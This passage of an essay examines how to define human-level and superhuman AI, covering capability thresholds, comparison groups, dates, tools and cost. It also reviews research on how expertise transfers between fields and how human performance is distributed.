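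Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2025 scales, keep humans as the reference in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). They want each level to correspond to the share of the world's population that would succeed. Most human test results come from narrow groups, so they asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. When they checked the estimates against known results, they were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on an international school exam.

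The original scales assumed that each level was ten times harder than the one below, but Romero and colleagues found that the increase varied widely between scales. One more level of "volume", which reflects how long a task takes to read and complete, cut the estimated success rate by a factor of about 32. For attention the factor was about 17, and for comprehension an extra level made almost no difference. The same level on two scales therefore didn't represent the same difficulty.

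Romero and colleagues deny that defining the scale by people is circular, noting that a unit of length based on the average human foot can also measure other objects. This defence is fair for tasks within the human range, but the analogy fails beyond it. A builder can lay a ruler end to end to measure a long wall, but nobody knows how to combine two tasks into one that is twice as hard. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that packing ten easy sums into one question makes people more likely to make a mistake without requiring better arithmetic.

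Hernández-Orallo's 2026 test comes closest to a scale that extends beyond people. It asks for the continuation of sequences such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A small language model replaces the C-test's programming language, and a rule in plain English counts as a program if the model can produce the right continuation from it. The difficulty of a question, in bits, is the lowest value that any such rule gives for:

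cost of the rule + log₂(length of the model's working)

A rule takes fewer bits to specify if the model assigns its wording a higher probability, given the sequence. The length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes while working out the answer. Each extra bit doubles the work of finding the rule.

The examiner generates the sequence from a rule, and so knows the answer without solving the problem. The examiner can therefore set questions that no human or existing AI can answer, and estimate their difficulty in advance. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set to 12 models. Performance fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and he estimates that the usable questions extend about 190 bits beyond the strongest model.

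A developer could apply a threshold on this scale without testing any humans. But the number of bits depends on which language model calculates it. That model also learned from human writing, so it assigns fewer bits to rules that people often write about. More importantly, nobody has shown what a system that can continue 200-bit sequences could do in a laboratory or a company, so there is currently little reason to set the threshold at 200 bits instead of 150.

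### Harm below human level

Many people want a threshold because they worry that AI could harm them, but that harm may not depend on AI reaching human level. A con artist who fools one person in ten and approaches 1,000 people a year finds 100 victims. A program that fools one person in a thousand succeeds a hundredth as often, but if it contacts ten million people, it finds 10,000 victims. Harm doesn't require general ability either. A computer worm that can only copy itself can shut down a hospital's network.

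AI can also reach a result without the skills a human would need. Early superhuman chess programs probably had worse intuition than grandmasters and won by searching many more moves. A research system with poor judgement about which experiments are promising might make up for it by running all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for systems that combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. For example, Go programs that could beat the best humans had a weakness that much less skilled players could exploit once they knew about it. An AI's lack of a human skill is therefore reassuring only if the harm in question requires that skill.

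Exceeding the human peak isn't a sign of danger either, since Stockfish does so and threatens nobody.

Still, replacing humans completely can matter a lot when human work is the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work in a field of research instantly, while people do the other 20 percent at their old speed. The research can then go at most five times as fast. If AI does 99 percent, the limit is 100 times, and if it does everything, human speed no longer sets a limit. But as with scarce experts, AI only has to match the people who do that work now, not the best in the world.

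Thresholds can instead refer to effects, such as whether a system would help an amateur build a weapon, so nobody has to identify the best human. But each harm needs its own threshold, and people can only write one for a harm they have thought of.

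## The case for a human peak fixed by date, group and tools

Some researchers keep humans as the standard for AI but argue that "the best humans" is an incomplete description. It defines a level of ability only when it specifies which people, at what date, with what tools, for how long and at what cost. These researchers agree with critics that "human level" is vague, but think a more detailed definition can fix that.

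### Tens of thousands of experts from 2010

*From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gives the most ambitious definition of this kind. It defines ASI as a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. The group can be drawn from the entire human population, and the system is compared with the best performance the group could achieve, so if one brilliant person would do better than a committee, the system has to beat that person.

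Genewein and colleagues say an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other products of culture available in 2010. The ASI must also be about ten or more times faster. Against a group of 20,000, it would have about one year to outdo 200,000 person-years of work. Millions of copies working in parallel can count as one ASI.

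The yardstick has a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a standard that allows whatever tools exist keeps rising. In the extreme case, no system could ever exceed it. Suppose a company builds a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. If the humans in the comparison may use any tool, they can use the machine and submit its answers as their own, so the machine can only tie with them. Banning that machine doesn't help, because with enough time they could build another. The 2010 date prevents the group from using an existing superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues think ten years would be too short to build one.

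Ten years may be long enough to build a narrower system, though. Tens of thousands of experts who started work on Go in 2010 might have built a program like the one DeepMind, with far fewer people, used to beat Lee Sedol in 2016. An ASI would then have to beat that program. If the experts were limited to the chips and software of 2010, the ASI would only have to beat the best human players. The definition fixes the tools at the start of the ten years but doesn't settle whether the group may invent new ones.

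### When people no longer help

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This is close to what Arbital calls efficiency. It is a higher bar than beating people, since chess engines reached efficiency about ten years after they could beat any human.

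They set this definition aside partly because it sets such a high bar, and partly because it could suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer improve the system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results that humans find worthwhile. The second reason is more an objection to the name than to the test. The test also has a practical advantage, since anyone with access to the system can try it without imagining the experts of 2010.

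*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build AI agents for business tasks, comes close to such a test, although it was designed for a different purpose. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant. On most tasks, the better of the two outscored an agent that ran on Opus 4.8 without human help, so people still seem to have added something. But neither side was consistently ahead, and the comparison favours the humans because it sets the better of two human attempts against the average of three AI attempts.

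### The capability envelope

Imas and colleagues give the comparison with groups a mathematical form. They describe each person by a profile, a list of scores for task skills such as coding and writing, plus one score for coordination, the ability to work well with others. A team's profile is the average of its members' profiles. The capability envelope is the set of all profiles that some mix of people could have, which mathematicians call the convex hull of the individual profiles:

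envelope = all sums w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ, where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1

Here y₁ to yₖ are the profiles of k types of people, and each type's weight is its share of the team. With only coders and writers, the envelope is a straight line between their two profiles, and a team with equal shares of each is at the midpoint.

An AI system inside the envelope is "minimal AGI", because some human team has the same profile. A supercompetent system beats the best specialist at every task. It also has better task skills than every possible team, because an average can't be higher than the highest score in it. A system that beats the whole envelope, on coordination as well as task skills, is superintelligent.

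These categories don't cover every system. A system that scores 8 at both coding and writing is outside the envelope, because no mix of coders and writers averages more than 5 at both. But it isn't supercompetent, because the coders still code better.

Coordination needs its own condition because excellent workers can get in each other's way. In the toy economy, the output per worker of a team with n members is:

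competence × e^(1.75n/(1+n)) × (1+n)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. In the last factor, c is the team's average coordination score. If c is below 1, this factor shrinks as the team grows, and at some point adding people lowers output per worker. Coders and writers score 0.75, and their teams do best with six members. If c is above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the team gets. Imas and colleagues call an AI system with c above 1 supercooperative, and in their toy economy a superintelligence must also meet this condition. Unlike their other conditions, this one doesn't depend on how good humans are.

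Copies of a supercompetent system can therefore produce less than the same number of people. Suppose the system scores 10 at both coding and writing, better than anyone in the economy, but only 0.1 for coordination. By the formula, six copies produce about 47 units as a team, or 77 if they work separately, while three human coders and three human writers produce 83.

The envelope allows an exact comparison only after someone has supplied the scores. A coder's score of 9 depends on the coder's tools and training, so it applies only to a particular date. The envelope also leaves out cost. In the toy economy, coders and writers still have jobs when AI first beats everyone at every task, because a copy of the AI costs 1 unit to run and people will work for as little as 0.25.

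### Time, speed and price

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes time the main condition in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. A "1-hour AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get an hour for each. Ngo extends this to groups with the (t, n)-AGI, which beats any n people working together for time t. By superintelligence, Ngo typically means a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year. *From AGI to ASI* uses a group with billions fewer people but allows it ten years, which may make its bar the harder one to beat on work whose steps must follow one another.

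A reader replied that it also matters what people know before the clock starts. The physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because of intuitions he had built up over many years. Ngo thought it unfair to test an AI on the specific questions that an expert has been studying. A threshold could include or exclude such questions, but it has to state which.

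Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds speed and price to the comparison in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. An AI meets Greenblatt's threshold if it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. The experts may use only AI systems that were available by January 2023. Otherwise they might hand most of the work to the AI being tested, and the test would compare that AI with itself.

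Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as the experts, then noticed that the AI's success could make it fail this condition. Once AI outperforms experts, employers need fewer of them, so their wages fall. Employers also want more computing power, so its price rises, until they hardly care whether they pay for experts or for AI. One solution is to use the prices that earlier trends would predict if AI had not affected them.

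### A complete threshold

A threshold therefore has to state the tasks, the people and how they work together, the date, their tools and preparation, the time they get, the AI's speed and cost, and how large a win counts. Here is an example for finding security flaws in software:

> Testers hide 200 flaws in 50 new programs. An AI system is superhuman at this task if it finds at least 10 percent more of them than any team of five people could. The five may be anyone who worked in software security in January 2026. They get a month to prepare and two weeks for the test, and may use any tool available in January 2026 except AI. The system also gets two weeks, and may cost no more than the team's pay at January 2026 prices.

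Suppose the best possible team would find 100 flaws and the system finds 120. The system passes because it needed to find 110. The table changes one condition at a time, using invented scores.

| Condition | Change | Best humans | AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As stated | 100 | 120 | Passes |
| Group | Fifty people instead of five | 150 | 120 | Fails |
| Date | People and tools of January 2028 | 115 | 120 | Fails |
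| Tools | Humans may use the AI of January 2026 | 130 | 120 | Fails |
| Time | Humans get six months | 140 | 120 | Fails |
| Speed | System gets one day | 100 | 105 | Fails |
| Cost | System may cost a tenth of the team's pay | 100 | 90 | Fails |
| Margin | System must find 25 percent more | 100 | 120 | Fails |

Real verdicts can change in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which about forty outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, with 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 very hard questions. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini beat the average team but lost to the eight teams combined, when a question counted as solved if any team solved it. Time can matter as much as the group. According to Forethought, a research organisation, the best AI systems in early 2025 could beat experts at some AI research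 tasks with a two-hour limit, but people did better with more time. The date can matter too. A chess program rated 2850 would be above every human on the December 2026 list but below Carlsen in 2014.

Testers don't always control which tools the human participants use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that some of its human scores may be too high because those participants had AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, requires developers to report at least how much time the humans had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they motivated people to do well.

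*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, under unusually many fixed conditions. Humans and AI systems each had 40 hours of computing on one chip, to be used within 120 hours, and the same AI coder carried out everyone's experiments. The human experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and their best attempt on each task was the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this result depends on the tasks, the computing budget, the coder and the experts' skill.

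The result may also depend on what the AI knows about the scoring. On four of the tasks, the older Opus 5.0 was about 1.12 times as efficient as the experts when it had access to the scoring rule, but only 0.54 times as efficient when it did not. The experts always had the rule, so the second comparison is unfair to the AI, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

A margin of victory can mislead too. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly by a statistical margin over teams of experts who work under the same constraints. For each type of task, the margin is:

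average lead / (spread of the leads / √number of tasks)

An AI passes if its average lead is at least 2 standard errors. Suppose it leads by 1 point on average and the leads have a standard deviation of 10 points. Its margin is 1 standard error with 100 tasks and 2 with 400 similar tasks, so it passes the longer test without being any better. This kind of margin shows whether a lead is real, but a threshold also has to specify how big the lead must be.

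### Arbitrary dates and imaginary experts

Such conditions are arbitrary, but so are many useful limits, including the voting age. Nobody can give a good reason for choosing ten years over twelve. Genewein and colleagues don't claim much precision, and in their summary they mention only "thousands" of experts working for years, with no date. An arbitrary condition does harm mainly when the verdict depends on it. In chess, the date doesn't affect the verdict, because Stockfish would beat the champion of any year. If the number of experts changes the verdict, as when a system beats five but loses to fifty, a tester can report both results.

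A more serious problem is that a threshold with these conditions may no longer serve its purpose. One argument for the human peak was that nobody can check a system's work above it. But people who check AI systems in 2027 will have the tools of 2027, including other AI systems. They would learn little about whether they can check a system's work by comparing it with experts who had 2010 technology. The purpose of a threshold can settle many of the choices that look arbitrary. A fixed date suits someone who wants to track progress over decades, while someone worried about oversight should allow current tools. An employer deciding whether to replace workers needs current prices.

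The hypothetical group is harder to defend. Nobody can send tens of thousands of people back to 2010 for ten years. Even if someone could, the result would depend on luck and on who led the group, and "well-coordinated" has no agreed meaning at that scale. The description therefore fits a range of possible results rather than one definite level.

If an AI system solves a problem that a whole field has failed to solve for decades, this is some indirect evidence that the system would probably beat the hypothetical group on that problem. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's AI-generated proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians had worked on the equations for decades, though never as a coordinated group of tens of thousands. The proof also concerns only one problem, while the definition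 covers virtually all tasks.

Testers could avoid part of the difficulty by paying experts to do a set of tasks now, with current tools, and comparing AI systems with those results for years afterwards. Greenblatt's rule is harder to apply, because experts can stop using AI released after January 2023 but can't forget what they have learned from it. Recorded results also cover only groups that somebody can afford to hire. At Jaffe and Sherburn's figure of $119 an hour for experts, hiring 10,000 people for 2,000 hours a year over ten years would cost about $24 billion for a single problem.

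## Whether excellence in one field carries over to others

How far the best all-round person falls short of the best human performance on each task depends on how much excellence in one field carries over to others. Psychologists have found that learning one skill usually does not improve another. People who are good at one thing do tend to be good at others, whatever the cause, but only to a limited extent.

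### Real and scrambled chessboards

A chess master can look at a position for five seconds and rebuild most of it from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether this is because masters have excellent memories. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each saw a board for five seconds and then tried to set up the same position on an empty one. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Others were real positions with their pieces scattered at random.

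On real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On scrambled boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, but if each contains four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 or more.

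The 1973 experiment had only three players, and its result was not typical. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with scrambled boards, and in all but the 1973 one the strongest players remembered more than the weakest. But the advantage was small. An extra 400 Elo points went with remembering about one more piece on a scrambled board, compared with about five more on a real one. This fits the original explanation, since a few familiar groups of pieces appear by chance even on a scrambled board.

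Mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 non-experts of similar age, gender and education. The experts remembered more of the mathematical material when it had a meaningful structure. They were also more creative at mathematics, but no more creative in general. Much of an expert's advantage seems to come from knowledge that is useful only in that field.

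### Lessons and practice

If skills carried over easily, chess lessons should make children better at school mathematics, and at first sight the lessons help. *Your move* describes a meta-analysis that pooled 24 studies of chess lessons. Young people who took the lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on cognitive and academic tests than those who didn't. An improvement of that size would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

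Well-designed studies cast doubt on far transfer, in which learning one skill improves a very different one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller effects. In a well-designed study, for example, the comparison group also does some new activity, so that extra attention and excitement can't explain the difference. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and reached a similar conclusion.

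Researchers still disagree about whether music training improves other abilities. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect of music lessons, though it also describes far transfer as rare. Many of these studies follow children through a short course, so they can't show what ten years of serious training would do.

The time that serious training takes is another obstacle to all-round excellence. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues studied violinists and pianists. According to *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, the most accomplished had spent an average of about 10,000 hours practicing alone by early adulthood. Ericsson and his colleagues argued that differences in ability are largely explained by differences in deliberate practice, or activities designed to improve performance.

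Brooke Macnamara and colleagues tested that claim in a 2014 meta-analysis. Practice accounted for 26 percent of the variation in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sport, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. The figure for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained. In his reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson wrote that researchers still need better measures of the amount and quality of different kinds of practice.

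Whichever side is right, even a person with a talent for everything could reach the top in only a few fields, because practice takes so long. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, 10,000 hours of practice take five years, and doing the same in ten fields would take fifty.

### People who are good at many things

The evidence for broad ability is much older than these experiments. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the general factor in 1904. It is a weighted total of a person's scores on many mental tests, with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of what the tests have in common. The factor doesn't show why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others, and a single underlying ability is only one possible explanation.

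*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes a meta-analysis in which chess players scored about half a standard deviation above non-players in skills such as planning, reasoning and working with numbers. Chess lessons seem to do little for these skills, so the most likely explanation is that able people are more inclined to take up chess and stay with it.

Even with a correlation of this kind, the best person in one field is still far from the best in another. Suppose two abilities follow the bell curve. The best person in a million would score about 4.75 standard deviations above average on the first, and the best guess for their score on the second is 4.75 times the correlation between the two. The table shows how many people in the same million would beat that predicted score on the second ability.

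| Correlation between the abilities | Expected second score, in standard deviations above average | People in a million who would score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | About 77,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | About 8,700 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | About 70 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | About 9 |

If mathematical and writing ability had a correlation of 0.5, the best mathematician in a city of a million people would probably be among the top 1 percent of its writers, but thousands of people would write better. Even if the correlation were 0.9, much higher than anyone would expect, several people would still write better.

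General ability does seem to keep mattering near the top, though. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, begun in 1971, gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a US university entrance test. The SAT is designed for 16- to 18-year-olds, so it can separate very able children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) compared what three groups from the study had achieved as adults.

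| Score at age 12 or 13 | Doctorate | Peer-reviewed publication | US National Science Foundation grant | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least top 1 percent | 24% | 21% | 2.3% | 5% |
| At least top 0.5 percent | 31% | 32% | 3.8% | 13% |
| Top 0.01 percent | 44% | 24% | 6% | 15% |

About 2 percent of the US population has a doctorate and about 1 percent holds a patent, so all three groups did very well. Differences within the top 1 percent also predicted achievement, which counts against the popular claim that extra intelligence stops helping beyond an IQ of about 120. The top group published less than the middle one, but its members were on average ten years younger (38) when researchers recorded their achievements.

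These achievements are well below the human peak. Someone can get a patent for inventing something new and useful without being among the world's best inventors. More than half of the top group had no doctorate, so people with exceptional test scores at 12 still vary widely in what they go on to achieve.

### Studying only the best

Among professional basketball players, height has almost no correlation with performance, and some studies find a slightly negative one. Height still helps in basketball, but short people rarely become professionals, so a study of professionals leaves out most of the people who would show that it does. Statisticians call this range restriction. It affects evidence for specialised skill as well as for general ability.

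A formula gives the size of the effect when researchers select people by their score on one of the two measures:

correlation in the selected group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the population. If researchers study only the top 1 percent on a test, u is about 0.31. A correlation of 0.5 between that test and later success then shrinks to about 0.18, although each extra point on the test still predicts the same gain in later success on average.

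A 2016 meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues found a similar pattern for practice, which explained 18 percent of the variation in performance among athletes in general but only 1 percent among elite athletes. Elite athletes all practise a great deal, so the small figure doesn't show that they could have reached that level without it. Likewise, a weak link between intelligence and success among scientists doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant for becoming a scientist.

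Range restriction also means that the general factor predicts less about differences among the very best performers than it may seem to. Much of the correlation across a whole population comes from differences between strong and weak performers, so it can be high even when the order of the top ten in mathematics barely predicts their order in writing.

Studying only successful people can even reverse the relationship between two variables, which makes a large recent review harder to interpret. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. It found that early stars and adult stars were mostly different people. In chess, the world's top ten under-14 players and the top ten adults were nearly 90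 percent different people.

That figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because it is a percentage of everyone in either group. If two lists of ten share two names, they contain 18 people, 16 of whom are on only one list. The lists are therefore 89 percent different, even though a fifth of the young stars succeeded as adults. Güllich and colleagues also report that children in the top 1 percent for mental ability and adults in the top 5 percent for earnings are 99 percent different. But the second group is five times as large, so the figure would be 80 percent even if all those children became top earners. Early success is still a strong sign of later success. Athletes who reached international junior championships were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach the senior ones.

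Among adults near the top, the very best had often been weaker when young than those just below them. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those who reached fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. In a much larger comparison, future Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less-cited early work than nominees who never won.

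Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), objects that selection alone can produce this pattern. In an invented example, 30 of 100 scientists with a strong early record later make a great discovery, as do 90 of 900 with a weaker record. A committee nominates everyone who has a strong early record or a great discovery, then gives prizes to the discoverers. A strong early record triples a scientist's chance of a prize, from 10 to 30 percent. But among nominees, 30 percent of those with strong early records win, compared with all of those with weaker ones, so early success appears to be a handicap.

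Güllich and colleagues reply that range restriction can't explain a negative relationship. This is true of the simple kind described by the formula, which shrinks a correlation without changing its sign, but selection on a mixture of qualities can change the sign, as in the invented example. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* used simulations and records from chess and athletics to show that selection can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of early advantages. The negative relationship therefore isn't good evidence that early success holds people back.

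Güllich and colleagues also found that the very best had practised more widely than their near-rivals. World-class athletes had also spent an average of nine years of their youth doing two other sports. This finding could have the same selection problem, and practising other fields isn't the same as excelling in them. One of the review's explanations is that trying several fields helps people find the one that suits them best. Finding that field would make little difference if talented people were equally good at everything.

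### Who the best human would be

The general factor gives some meaning to "the best humans" in the sense of the best all-round person, because somebody must have the highest total on any given set of tests, though who that is could change with the tests or their weights. But specialists would beat that person at nearly everything that takes years to learn, so an AI system could surpass the best all-round person and still be worse than thousands of people at any particular job.

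The per-task peak stays the same whether or not talents cluster. Specialisation only puts it further out of reach for any one person.

The collective peak benefits from specialisation, as with the coders and writers in the toy economy. But skills transfer poorly, so a team needs people who already have the right ones, and a group of brilliant chess players isn't a good substitute for a group of chemists.

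### What a high score means for a machine

An employer can reasonably assume that a person who passes a difficult law exam can also follow a conversation and remember what a client said yesterday. The exam doesn't test these skills, but people who can pass it nearly always have them. An AI system might pass without them, so the same score supports fewer conclusions about it. Similarly, a chess grandmaster is probably better than average at planning other things, while Stockfish can't plan anything except chess moves.

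Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, describes this as a problem of validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A written intelligence test may be valid for people, but a dog would score zero because it can't read, not because it has no intelligence. An AI can also score too high. Burden imagines a system that judges whether film reviews are positive by identifying each film and looking up its average rating online. It could do quite well without understanding the reviews.

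To check whether skills go together in AI systems, researchers treat the systems as test-takers and look for a general factor, and they usually find a strong one. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 AI models, counting different settings of the same model separately, on 12 benchmarks that included academic questions, coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the total variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a factor that accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation. This factor remained after adjusting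 for scores on a reasoning test.

So an AI model that is good at one of these benchmarks is usually good at the others. But this may be due as much to how companies build models as to how skills depend on one another. Newer models tend to have more computing power, more data and better training, which can improve many unrelated skills at once. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every score for release date cut the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the true change could be anything from a small rise to a drop of about 33 points. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted an older set of scores for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

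The correlations also depend on which tests and models are chosen. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, which would produce a general factor automatically. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation across five benchmarks, but with only 19 models. It also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though possibly from very few models. Even in Zhu's larger dataset, three factors predicted more of the variation in models' scores on professional work (81 percent) than a simple average of the other benchmarks did (77 percent). All these studies cover language models. If they had included chess engines and protein-folding programs, the correlations would probably have been much weaker.

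A general factor in AI, however strong, doesn't show that a system is equally good at everything by human standards. Imagine three models that outperform 90, 95 and 99 percent of people at algebra, but only 5, 10 and 20 percent at reading clocks. The models rank in the same order on both skills, and the correlation between the two is almost perfect. Yet by human standards, all three are much better at algebra than at reading clocks. Factor analysis can't detect this because it is based on how scores vary between models, not on how high they are compared with people's. A tester can use one benchmark to guess how a new model will rank among similar models on another, but not whether it will beat the best humans there.

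## How far the best stand above everyone else

A system that beats 99 percent of professionals may be almost level with the best of them or very far behind, depending on how much performance varies within the top 1 percent. Height roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult. Many people are ten thousand times as rich as the average adult, because wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, extreme values are far more common and the top few account for much of the total. Researchers disagree about whether human achievement is distributed more like height or wealth.

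### Papers, Grammys and seats in Congress

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that chemists and physicists had published. The number of authors with k papers was roughly proportional to 1/k², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 10,000 authors with one paper, it predicts 100 with ten papers and one with a hundred. About 61 percent of all authors would have only one paper.

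Lotka's law is a power law, so people with ten times a given output are rarer by the same factor, a hundred, however high that output is. A bell curve, by contrast, thins out increasingly fast. Raising the threshold from one standard deviation above average to two divides the number of people above it by about seven, but raising it from four to five divides the number by about 110.

Psychologists who study work have usually assumed that performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested this on 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The table gives three of their comparisons, which count people at least about three standard deviations above their group's average. The exponential column is a separate calculation, for a curve on which the number of people falls by the same factor with each extra paper or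 prize.

| Group | Achievement | Bell curve predicts | Exponential curve predicts | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,006 agriculture researchers | Ten or more papers in leading journals, 2000–2009 | 35 | 458 | 460 |
| 3,313 Grammy nominees | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 61 | 64 |
| 8,976 members of the US House | More than 13 terms | 13 | 164 | 173 |

O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that individual performance follows a power law. A power law fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 academic fields they studied, all 42 groups of entertainers and 31 of 42 groups of politicians.

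But the bell curve was easy to rule out. The agriculture researchers averaged 1.91 papers with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve would give more than a fifth of them fewer than zero papers. Ruling it out doesn't establish a power law. The exponential curve comes very close to all three counts, and some power laws would too, so we can't tell from these numbers which is right.

Aguinis later helped run a stricter test, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017), which compared seven curves on 229 samples that also included bank tellers, grocery checkers and electrical wirers. An exponential tail, a category that includes power laws that eventually bend downwards, fit best in 75 percent of the samples. Joo and colleagues link each shape to a way that gaps in output between people grow. They attribute pure power laws to rare, enormous jumps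 in output, and exponential tails to some people consistently adding to their total faster than others.

### What gets counted

In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied to the 2012 study, arguing that many of the extreme results come from how researchers measure performance. They set seven conditions for a fair measure. It should reflect what people do, combine many actions, include the full range of performers and the full range of performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and simulations, they found that scores tended to fit a bell curve better when the measure came closer to meeting these conditions.

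Leaving out weaker performers is enough to create a lopsided distribution. Suppose musical skill follows a bell curve and only people more than two standard deviations above average receive a nomination. About 73 percent of the nominees would be within half a standard deviation of the cut-off, and only 6 percent would be more than one standard deviation above it. Most nominees would be clustered near the cut-off, with a long tail to the right, even though skill in the whole population is distributed symmetrically.

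The alternative measures also have problems. Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings of employees fitted a bell curve, while several other indicators fitted an exponential curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis had left managers' ratings out because companies often tell managers to follow a bell curve, or correct the ratings of managers who don't.

So the shape of the distribution depends on what is measured. A bell curve may be close enough for how well people do a standard job in a standard week. But in lifetime counts of discoveries or hit records, the best are much further from the rest than a bell curve allows, though probably not as far as a pure power law would put them.

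### Output and ability

The gap between people's results can be much larger than the gap between their abilities. According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. But they would win every race against mediocre runners, so the gap would look infinite if measured by wins.

Small advantages can also multiply into large differences in output. William Shockley, whose 1957 study found tenfold gaps within laboratories, suggested that publishing a paper requires several separate abilities, from spotting a good problem to writing up the answer. If output is the product of eight such abilities, someone who is 50 percent better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). When many such factors vary independently, output follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

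Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, collected some extreme cases. The top 0.5 percent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1 percent stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median. People often buy a book because others are reading it, so this gap doesn't show that the top authors write 25 times better.

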